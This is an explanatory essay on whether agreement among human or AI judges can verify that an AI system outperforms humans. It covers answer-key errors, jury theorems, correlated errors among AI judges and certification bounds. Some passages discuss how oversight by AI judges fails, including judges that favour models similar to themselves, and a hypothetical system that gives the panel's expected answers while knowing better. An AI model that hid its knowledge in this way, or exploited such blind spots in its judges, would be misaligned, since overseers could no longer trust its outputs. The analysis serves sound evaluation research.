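# Can agreement among human judges verify that an AI system outperforms humans?

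## What it means to say that an AI system outperforms humans

An artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms humans at a task when it does the task better than people do. Establishing this requires a way to decide which did better. In chess, the result of the game decides it. For a medical diagnosis or a research-level physics question, evaluators often ask qualified people whether the system's answer is right, or whether they prefer it to a colleague's, and report how much those people agree. Their agreement is good evidence while they know more than the system, but it weakens once the system may know more. Experts can share a mistaken belief, and a system that has picked up the same belief will look better to them than one that has not.

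### Judges, answer keys and two kinds of accuracy

A *judge* is a person or AI system that evaluates an answer, and a *panel* is several judges who evaluate the same answers. A panel's *consensus* is the verdict it agrees on, whether by majority vote, unanimity or discussion. Judges rarely look at every answer. Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, automatically compare answers with an *answer key*, a set of reference answers fixed beforehand. People usually write the key or vote on it, so it can be wrong.

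We therefore need two figures. *True accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct, whether or not anyone can observe it. *Scored accuracy* is the share that match the answer key. Evaluators publish scored accuracy, and readers tend to treat it as true accuracy. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) criticized many benchmarks for confounding the two. They also derived conditions under which agreement alone can certify that a system beats the average person. Correcting the key narrows the gap between the two figures but doesn't close it. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had five workers review each suspected mistake in ten widely used datasets, and sometimes a correction was wrong even when all five agreed on it.

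A judge can come to accept an answer through persuasion or demonstration. *Persuasion* means getting a judge to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. *Demonstration* means showing that an answer is correct by a procedure whose result does not depend on the judge's opinion of the answer, such as a checked proof, a test or an observed outcome.

The difference between approval and accuracy matters for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model so that its answers earn more approval from human judges; in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judges are AI systems. Both methods raise approval, but they raise accuracy only to the extent that the judges approve of correct answers. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways for judges to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Towards Scalable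 Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each specialist only about the option in their own field, so that a "no" rules out one answer even when nobody available could pick the right one.

### Better than whom?

"Outperforms humans" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The narrowest claim is that a system correctly answered a particular question that people got wrong. Even strong evidence for this doesn't show how often the system is right.

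Claims that an AI system is more accurate than humans over many questions need a human benchmark. Suppose three doctors answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80, 85 and 96 right, for an average of 87. Their majority vote could be right on 81 to 100 questions, depending on how often two of them make the same mistake. A system that gets 90 right is more accurate than the average doctor and less accurate than the best one, and may or may not be more accurate than the majority vote. Xu and colleagues chose the average as their benchmark, which they defined as the accuracy of picking one annotator at random for each question.

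Published claims have not always been so careful. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, re-examined the human scores in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which the best systems then beat "humans" in six. The human score was an average of individual scores for a task about word senses, but a majority vote among crowdworkers for most of the others. The systems answered the full test set, while in most tasks the people answered a sample of 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of the test. Some of the answers marked correct were also plainly wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but test-takers had to answer "true" when asked whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. None of these comparisons pitted a system against the best available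 human, as IBM did when its chess machine Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov.

Any headline figure should come with these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to publish the baseline statistic with its uncertainty, and to justify the choice of statistic if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model.

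Saying that people prefer a system's answers is different from saying that the system is more accurate than people. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), non-expert annotators judged the labels that image-recognition systems had given to photographs. On average, they could not tell the systems' predictions, some of which were wrong, from the official labels. This shows that the judges found the systems' answers acceptable, but it doesn't establish that the answers were correct or that the systems were more accurate than the judges.

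### What settles a task

How much this matters depends on what can settle the task.

A contest can settle some claims that an AI system outperforms humans. The result doesn't depend on the players' opinions of each other's moves, and the margin can show how large the gap is. The Spectator's *man and machine* reports that a chess engine playing without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in online blitz games. But the result covers only the opponents faced. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what we should make of a hypothetical Deep Blue that defeats the world champion and then loses to an amateur.

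In other tasks, a computer can check the result, whether or not people find it plausible, by running a program against tests or verifying a formal proof line by line.

A third group of claims can be checked only once an outcome is known. Accident rates can show whether self-driving cars crash less than human drivers do. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gives a harder case, in which an AI system finds cancer on scans where no doctor can see any. If the system is scored against the doctors' readings, these findings count as errors and lower its score. A year later, doctors can diagnose cancer in some of those patients, but the system gets credit only if somebody goes back and checks the earlier scans.

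For the remaining tasks, expert opinion is the only standard available. Some are matters of taste. *TASTE* (2026) collects votes from panels of five on AI-generated graphic designs, and a single rater agrees with the panel about 74% of the time. A model that reached 80% would predict the vote better than a typical rater, but this would not mean it had better taste, and it is unclear what observation could show that it did. Other tasks have a correct answer that existing practice never reveals. Manheim imagines a system that recommends treatments that doctors consider a mistake but that would work better than theirs. Because the doctors reject the recommendations, no patient receives the treatments, and nobody finds out that they work better.

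In this last group, comparing an AI system with an average of human ratings can mislead. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) has people rate figures from scientific papers. An AI system came within one point of the panel's mean rating 93.4% of the time, whereas two human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The mean is an easier target than another person's rating because averaging smooths out individual quirks. *SciFigQual-Bench* cautions that closeness to the mean is not evidence of superhuman skill at checking captions.

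### When grandmasters grade the engines

Manheim uses a thought experiment about chess to show how human judgment can work as a measure of AI progress for years and then fail. He starts in 1970, when the best program, Mac Hack VI, wins the occasional tournament but is no match for a grandmaster. People have in fact ranked chess engines by having them play, but Manheim imagines researchers asking grandmasters to grade the moves that programs choose. For decades, the resulting rankings roughly match the engines' real strength. In the late 1990s the method begins to fail, because the moves that grandmasters favour are no longer always the ones that win. A decade later, every engine is stronger than the best human, and the grades are meaningless as a measure of strength.

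While the engines are weaker than the grandmasters, most of their departures from a grandmaster's choice are blunders, and marking them down ranks the engines correctly. Once an engine calculates further than the grandmaster, many of its departures are improvements, but the graders still mark them down. A grandmaster could not solve this by playing against the engine, because he would lose either way and, Manheim argues, could not necessarily tell an engine slightly better than himself from one that is vastly better. Games between engines can solve it, because they supply opponents of superhuman strength and the result is decided by the rules of the game rather than by graders.

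Most tasks have no equivalent of a game between engines. Researchers are left with the grades.

### A panel, an AI and a copy

In a hypothetical test, a panel of experts writes the answer key for 100 questions. The key is right on 90 of them, but nobody knows which 10 are wrong. An AI system answers 97 of the questions correctly, so its true accuracy is seven percentage points higher than the panel's. Its score, however, is the percentage of its answers that match the key.

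On the 90 questions where the key is right, the AI matches the key whenever it answers correctly. On the other 10, it matches only by giving the same wrong answer as the panel. Its score therefore depends on where its three errors fall. If all three fall among the 90, it matches the key on 87 of those and on none of the 10, which it answers correctly, so it scores 87. If all three fall among the 10 and repeat the panel's wrong answers, it matches on all 90 and on those three, so it scores 93. Other arrangements give scores in between.

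A second system has learned to reproduce the panel's answers, including the mistakes. Like the panel, it is right on 90 questions, but it scores 100 because its answers always match the panel's.

| System | Truly right | Matches where the key is right | Matches where the key is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all 3 errors where the key is right | 97 | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| AI, all 3 errors where the key is wrong, but with different wrong answers | 97 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
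| AI, all 3 errors where the key is wrong, with the panel's wrong answers | 97 | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| Copy of the panel | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A flawless system would score 90, and a system can score higher only by repeating some of the panel's errors. An AI that scored 93 would therefore lose three points by correcting its last three mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, applies this reasoning to its own labels. It estimates from 197 clips that they are about 97.1% accurate, so a system with a measured accuracy much above that would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes.

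Inferring a system's true accuracy from its score is no easier. With this key, a system that scores 93 might be right on as many as 97 questions, if the panel is wrong in all seven disagreements, or on as few as 83, if the system is wrong in all seven.

Something like the copying system exists. ImageNet is a collection of photographs used for over a decade to test image recognition. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Under the new labels, the accuracy of general-purpose models that handle text and images, such as GPT-5.4, rose by five to six percentage points, while models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained between 0.05 and 1.2 points. On single-object images where the old and new labels conflict, the order reversed, with GPT-5.4 right on 46% and EVA-02,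 the strongest ImageNet-trained model overall, right on 36%. Part of the general rise reflects a more lenient rule that accepts any of several correct labels, and the annotators could see suggestions from AI models, which may have influenced them.

Earlier work had shown the copying more directly. Photographs that ImageNet labels "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own ImageNet categories. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that a system choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which of several correct answers the labellers tended to pick, a skill that raises the score but is unrelated to recognising computers.

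An answer key written by experts can still contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, passed only 668 of them unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not resolve the remaining 689. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit the physics portion, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol went from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because the physicists removed 86 questions they judged defective. The model's number of correct answers fell slightly, from roughly 95 out of 202 to roughly 91 out of 116. The physicists may well have been right to remove those questions. But they reviewed only questions on which all of the model's attempts in an earlier set of runs had been marked wrong, so they would not have caught questions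 on which the model's answer matched a faulty key.

The same blind spot hides the copy's errors in the 100-question example. Evaluators who have only the panel's key see one system score about 90 and another score 100. They can recheck the questions on which the first system departed from the key, and they will find the panel's mistake if it was obvious. If they share the panel's belief, they will uphold the key. The copy never departs from the key, so it gives them nothing to recheck. Its perfect score also doesn't show whether it knows no better than the panel or knows better and gives the expected answer anyway. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that when a system can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and more, the extra ability leaves no trace in what the evaluator sees. Without a better key, how could evaluators tell these two systems apart?

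## When agreement among judges is evidence that an answer is right

Evaluators who doubt an answer key can ask more judges. One expert may be mistaken about a question, but it seems much less likely that eleven are. Whether the extra judges help depends on how often each is right and whether they make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the mathematical case for large panels in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. It assumes that an odd number of judges vote, that each has the same probability of being right, and that their votes are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If each judge is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

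If three judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35.2% of the time, which is less often than a single judge.

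| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2% |

Adding judges strengthens whatever tendency the individual judges have, including a tendency to err. Judges may be right 70% of the time on a whole test but only 40% of the time on one kind of question, such as questions with a tempting wrong answer. A larger panel would then make the consensus more accurate on most of the test and less accurate on those questions.

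The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. When judges vote on graphic designs, as in *TASTE*, a larger panel gives a steadier estimate of what people like, but there may be no correct choice.

Condorcet's conclusions remain controversial even where a correct answer exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some later theorems are attempts to derive them from better premises, while others support rival conclusions, such as that a small group can be the best size or that even a very large group can be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two main premises, independence and competence, are in tension.

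### Shared errors and the effective number of judges

Experts in the same field have usually learned from the same textbooks. Suppose their textbook is sound on 80% of questions, where each expert is right 82.5% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right 20% of the time. Overall, each expert is right 70% of the time, as in the table. But a majority of eleven is now right about 80% of the time instead of 92%. The majority is almost always right where the textbook is sound and almost always wrong where it misleads, so even a majority of a thousand experts would be right no more than 80% of the time.

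Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be both competent and independent on the same set of questions. Across all the questions, these experts are competent but not independent, because one expert's mistake is a sign that the textbook has misled the others too. Their votes are independent within the misleading questions, but the experts are not competent on those.

A standard formula measures how much shared errors reduce the information in a panel. Let r be the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. When the votes are correlated, the variance of their average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges whose average vote would have that same variance:

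effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the textbook example, r is about 0.3, so the eleven experts provide about as much information as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2.75 independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/r, so no panel with a correlation of 0.3 provides more information than about 3.3 independent judges.

This formula concerns the variance of the average vote. It doesn't give the accuracy of the majority, which also depends on how the judges' errors overlap. Suppose two panels of three judges answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In panel A, all three judges are wrong on the same 15 questions, and each judge is also wrong alone on a different 15 questions. In panel B, no question is answered wrong by all three judges, but each pair of judges is wrong together on a different 15 questions.

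| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each judge gets right | 70 | 70 |
| Errors that any two judges have in common | 15 | 15 |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Effective number of judges | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Questions the majority gets right | 85 | 55 |

Three independent judges would have a correct majority on about 78 questions. Panel A does better because its judges share errors on only 15 questions, and no more than one judge is wrong on any of the other 85. In panel B, whenever one judge is wrong, at least one other judge makes the same error, and the majority is less accurate than any single judge.

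### When another believer adds evidence

Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by asking how a layperson should treat a crowd of experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinion that he can use to check them, so he needs other evidence about who is reliable. Goldman compares him to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether an eyewitness was there and how good her eyesight is.

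Goldman argues that an additional believer adds evidence only if his belief is at least partly independent of the beliefs already counted. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, then learning that a thousand of them agree with him gives a novice no more evidence than learning the guru's opinion did.

The argument is an application of Bayes' theorem. Suppose the novice already knows that expert X believes a claim, and then learns that Y believes it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

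probability that Y agrees with X if X is right / probability that Y agrees with X if X is wrong

If Y would agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and 30% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement triples the odds that X is right. If Y always agrees with X, Y's agreement doesn't change the odds, because it is equally likely whether X is right or wrong. Y doesn't need to have investigated the claim separately. A student who could never have found her teacher's proof, but who would probably notice a mistake in it, is independent enough for her agreement to count as evidence.

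In 2020 the philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a formal proof that agreement among experts is better evidence of truth when the experts are more autonomous. Autonomous experts, in his sense, do not accept a claim directly because others accept it, and his proof treated autonomy as statistical independence. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts that autonomy is valuable but rejects the proof. Dellsén assumed that more autonomous and less autonomous experts are equally likely to agree on a true claim. But less autonomous experts agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all of their extra agreement is on false claims.

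An example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a group of autonomous experts unanimously accepts it 40% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Their agreement makes the claim 80% likely. A dependent group that accepts it 40% of the time if true and 20% if false fits Dellsén's assumption, and its agreement makes the claim only 67% likely. But a dependent group could also accept it 60% of the time if true and 10% if false, in which case its agreement makes the claim 86% likely. We can't tell from correlation alone which of these groups we have.

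Wright's own argument for autonomy is that experts who think for themselves criticize a claim in more ways and so are less likely to accept a false one. This works only if the experts also differ in what they know, since ten identical experts working separately would in effect check the same evidence ten times. The argument also allows for useful discussion. Two specialists who can't rule out every alternative alone may manage it together, and their votes become more correlated because both have found the right answer. Wright acknowledges that the argument depends on a claim about how groups reason, not on probability theory. I think that is the right basis, but it means someone has to examine how a particular panel reached its verdict.

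### What the votes alone can show

Evaluators often know only the percentage of answers on which their judges agreed, which can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges look at 200 answers, and each approves 190 and rejects 10. They both approve 181 answers and both reject one, so they agree on 182, or 91%. But two judges who each approved a random 95% of the answers would agree on about 90.5%, because they would both approve about 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95) and both reject about 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05).

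*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges barely agree about which answers are bad. One judge approved nine of the ten answers that the other rejected.

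A high kappa would not show that the judges are right, though. Experts who all repeated the same textbook's wrong answers would have a high kappa on those questions.

Choosing a different statistic doesn't solve this problem, because no analysis of the votes alone can tell an accurate panel from an inaccurate one. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" to 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each judge on a panel is right 80% of the time. If the correct answer to every question were reversed and the votes stayed the same, the correct answer would be "yes" to 40 questions, and each judge would be wrong 80% of the time. Every rate of agreement and every kappa would still be the same, because they are calculated only from the votes.

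In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating judges' error rates when the correct answers are unknown. Their model gives each judge separate error rates and treats the judges' votes on a question as independent given the correct answer. A computer first estimates the answers from the votes, then uses those answers to estimate how reliable each judge is. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable judges, and repeats the process until the estimates barely change.

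The model fits a good panel and a bad panel equally well, so telling them apart requires the added assumption that the judges are, on the whole, better than chance. In practice, this assumption is usually built into the first step, which takes the provisional answers from the tally of votes. It is reasonable for nurses reading thermometers, but much less secure for questions that may be beyond the judges' expertise. A few questions with independently known answers would be enough to distinguish a good panel from a bad one, as long as the judges do about as well on the other questions. The model also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which can be false. Judges who share errors agree with one another, and the method may wrongly rate them as reliable because of it.

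### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI systems as judges. Some use panels of models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes, but recent measurements suggest that they mostly make the same ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges. In one task, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The panel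 was wrong 9% of the time when it was unanimous.

Using models from different companies did little to help. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, below a simple majority vote. Across four datasets, it never closed more than about a tenth of the gap to the prediction that assumes independence.

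Some of these "errors" are disputable because people disagree about many of the items. Ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth between four and six independent ones.

The most accurate models may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers and checked their choices against an answer key. Among ten judges built from five small models, errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 92% on average over 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three gave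 only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Those three judges also show that the effective number does not measure accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven large and small models had an effective number of 3.8 and a majority accuracy of 91.5%, while the three strong models had an effective number of only 1.4 but reached 93.3%. On another dataset, about the safety of answers, the same three models' majority was right 68% of the time, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%, as also happened with panel B.

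Shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, an evaluator has 1,000 votes but far fewer independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled one part of the benchmark and found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time when they treated every vote as independent, but 52% when they counted each pair once. For mathematics questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

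A panel can add very little to the accuracy of its best judge. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models decide whether answers to test questions were correct, then formed every possible three-judge jury from the best five. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The gain of 0.06 points is about half the study's standard error, and it comes from the best of ten juries. The judges could see the reference answer, so the experiment shows little about judging without one.

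The same tendency appears outside judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

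I would be careful with that last finding, because some of the similarity may come from faulty answer keys. Suppose three judges are each right 96% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, but the key is wrong on 4% of the questions. When all three correctly reject the key's answer, they are all scored as wrong. Each judge's measured accuracy would be about 92%, and their scored errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for the three strong models. They tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report this for their ten small judges, which were right only about 63% of the time and made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would matter little. Checking by hand the pairs on which all three strong models rejected the key's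 answer would be more informative.

Errors that judges share matter most when the system being judged makes them too. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for scoring others. As with the panel's key in the 100-question example, a model gained points when it repeated the judge's mistakes and lost points when it answered those questions correctly. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

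Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias when judge models marked free-text answers without a key. They measured similarity with a relative of kappa that adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree by chance and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

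None of this shows that AI judges are worse than people. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared seven raters on 90 items: a non-expert, a professional annotation team and five AI models. Each rater used the abstracts of later astronomy papers to judge whether a research question had since been answered, partly addressed, posed again without an answer, or ignored. The kappa between the two human raters was only 0.17. Two of the newest models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but only 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the non-expert.

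The models might have been right and the people wrong, or the categories may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently, which is how Mao interprets the result. The two models that agreed most, at 0.71, were older and mostly used just two of the four labels, which may explain their high agreement. A developer who tested a judge only against another model could have reported a kappa of 0.60 for a task on which two careful human raters reached 0.17.

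## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A panel's votes can reveal an upper limit on its members' average accuracy, although they can't show whether the consensus is right. When two people give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so a panel whose members often contradict one another can't be very accurate on average. It may therefore be possible to show that an AI system outperforms them without knowing any of the correct answers.

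### Certifying that a system beats the average annotator

Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a test. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each annotator's accuracy, but this test only puts an upper bound on the average annotator's true accuracy and a lower bound on the system's. If the system's lower bound is above the average annotator's upper bound, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

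The ceiling comes from how often the annotators agree. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is at least the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right about an item, the others are at least as likely as usual to be right about it. This is reasonable if some items are easier than others. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, which gives

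agreement between i and j ≥ accuracy of i × accuracy of j

Averaging over all pairs turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy, so

average accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

The algebra holds exactly only if the mean includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. These self-pairs raise the ceiling, especially in a small panel. Xu and colleagues also use an approximate ceiling that leaves out the self-pairs. The two ceilings get closer as the panel grows.

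The floor comes from how often the system matches the panel's combined label, usually a majority vote. Some of these matches may be shared errors. Xu and colleagues assume that where the panel's label is wrong, the system is more likely to give the correct answer than to repeat the panel's mistake. The items on which it corrects the panel then at least make up for the items on which it repeats a mistake, so

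system's accuracy ≥ agreement with the panel's label

Under this assumption, the scored accuracy that benchmarks already report is a minimum for true accuracy.

Suppose each pair of three annotators agrees on 80% of items, and a model matches the majority on 95%. The approximate ceiling is √0.80, or 0.894. The strict ceiling uses the average agreement over all nine ordered pairs, including the three that pair an annotator with themselves, so it is √((3 × 1 + 6 × 0.80) / 9), or 0.931. The model's floor of 0.95 is above both.

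The agreement rates in a finite sample may be too high or too low by luck. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that an average over N items misses its true value by more than t in a given direction to exp(−2Nt²). Xu and colleagues add an allowance a to the annotators' agreement and subtract an allowance b from the model's, so that the floor and the ceiling just meet:

0.95 − b = √(0.80 + a)

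confidence score = 1 − exp(−2Na²) − exp(−2Nb²)

Their heuristic sets a to half the margin between floor and ceiling, or (0.95 − 0.894) / 2 = 0.028. That leaves 0.040 for b. With 1,000 items, the two chances of error are about 0.21 and 0.04, so the confidence score is about 0.75. Choosing the allowances to maximise the score would raise it to about 0.85.

Both figures use the approximate ceiling. With the strict ceiling, the margin is so small that the heuristic formula gives a negative score for 1,000 items, which is too few to certify anything. Reaching a score of about 0.82 would take 10,000 items. The score accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that one of the assumptions is false.

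### The original tests

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they knew. They generated 100 images, each containing 20 to 40 coloured objects, and asked ten crowdworkers which colour was the most common. They did the same for shapes with another 100 images. On average, the workers were right 83.6% of the time about colours and 54.2% of the time about shapes.

Both assumptions held. When one worker was right about a shape, another was right 58.6% of the time, slightly more often than usual. When the human label for a shape was wrong, the weaker of two image-recognition models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. The stronger model exceeded both ceilings with panels of more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes.

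They then applied the test to published results on two language datasets. The task in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is to rate how positive a sentence is, using either two or five classes. The task in Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) is to decide how two sentences are logically related, which is the same task Kohli gave to nine AI judges. The highest-scoring models they considered all date from 2020, so the results are dated.

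| Dataset | Annotators per item | Approximate ceiling | Strict ceiling | Best model's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 3 | 0.660 | 0.790 | 0.591 |
| SST, two classes | 3 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| SNLI | 5 | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 |

The best SNLI model, SemBERT, had a heuristic confidence score of 0.9997 on 10,000 items. The best two-class SST model, StructBERT, scored 0.47 because the test had 1,821 items and the margin was smaller. These scores again rely on the approximate ceiling. With the strict ceiling, SemBERT's score would be about 0.6.

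### Why the comparison is with the average

A model that passes may still be worse than the panel's majority vote. Suppose the three annotators in the example answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They are unanimous on 70 and split two to one on the other 30, and each of them is the odd one out ten times. Every pair then agrees on 80 questions. If the majority is always right, each annotator is right on 90 questions. A model that matches the majority on 95 questions is right on 95, so it beats each annotator but not the majority vote.

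The model may also be worse than the best annotator. If two annotators are always right and the third is right on 70 of the 100 questions, their pairwise agreement is 100%, 70% and 70%, which again averages 80%. The model passes with 95 correct answers, although two of the three annotators never make a mistake. The ceiling is also only approximate, since the annotators' average accuracy here is 90%, slightly above the supposed maximum of 89.4%.

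The more serious problem is that a model can pass the test even when it is less accurate than every annotator on the panel. Suppose the votes are the same, but the dissenter is right in all 30 splits. Each annotator is now right on 80 questions and the majority on only 70. A model that still matches the majority on 95 questions is right on at most 75. The test would put its accuracy at 95% or more and certify it as better than the annotators.

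The second assumption has failed. The majority gets 30 questions wrong, and the model repeats the mistake on at least 25 of them, so it corrects at most five. The copy of the panel in the earlier 100-question example breaks the assumption completely because it never corrects the panel.

Models trained on people's labels are the most likely to do this. In the colour and shape tests, the models learned from computer-generated images and had little chance to pick up the crowdworkers' mistakes. The SST and SNLI models learned from human labels much like those in the test. The assumption is therefore least likely to hold for SST and SNLI, where Xu and colleagues could not check it, and the success of the colour and shape tests does little to support it there.

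Xu and colleagues call their assumptions "mild" in the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, but in the paper itself they recommend checking them against a small set of independently verified answers. The set should include enough questions that the panel gets wrong, because only those test the second assumption. If the panel is right 95% of the time, a set of 200 questions would include only about ten that it gets wrong.

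### What disagreement proves on its own

The first assumption matters much less, because counting errors gives a ceiling without it. If two annotators disagree on 20 of 100 questions, they have made at least 20 errors between them, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. The same limit applies to every pair in the example, so the average accuracy of all three annotators is also at most 90%. This is lower than the strict ceiling of 93.1%, and it requires only that each question has one correct answer.

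For SNLI, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.886, which is still below SemBERT's floor of 0.919. Apart from sampling error, the remaining doubt about that certificate is whether the floor is valid.

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) extends this reasoning by considering every possible composition of the answer key and working out how accurate each judge could be under it. If no composition would let all the judges meet a required standard, at least one of them must fall short.

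The example comes from MT-Bench, a dataset in which judges compare two chatbot answers and choose A, B or a tie. On 25 pairs of answers, the dataset's creators chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times. GPT-4 chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times.

Suppose we require each judge to be right on more than two-thirds of the pairs where A is correct, and likewise for B and for ties. GPT-4 chose A four times, so A can be correct on at most five pairs. The creators chose B ten times, so B can be correct on at most 14. GPT-4 called three ties, so a tie can be correct on at most four. These limits add up to 23 pairs, but there are 25, so at least one judge must have failed the requirement, whatever the correct answers are.

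Corrada-Emmanuel puts the limit for this example at 46% instead of two-thirds, which appears to be a mistake. If the correct answer were A for six pairs, B for 15 and a tie for four, both judges could be right on at least two-thirds of the pairs in every category.

Corrada-Emmanuel suggests using such calculations as alarms for AI judges. An alarm would not identify which judge is at fault, or whether the problem is the test instead, since judges may disagree because a question has no correct answer. If both judges had given the same verdict on all 25 pairs, the method would have ruled nothing out, because they could both be right every time or wrong every time.

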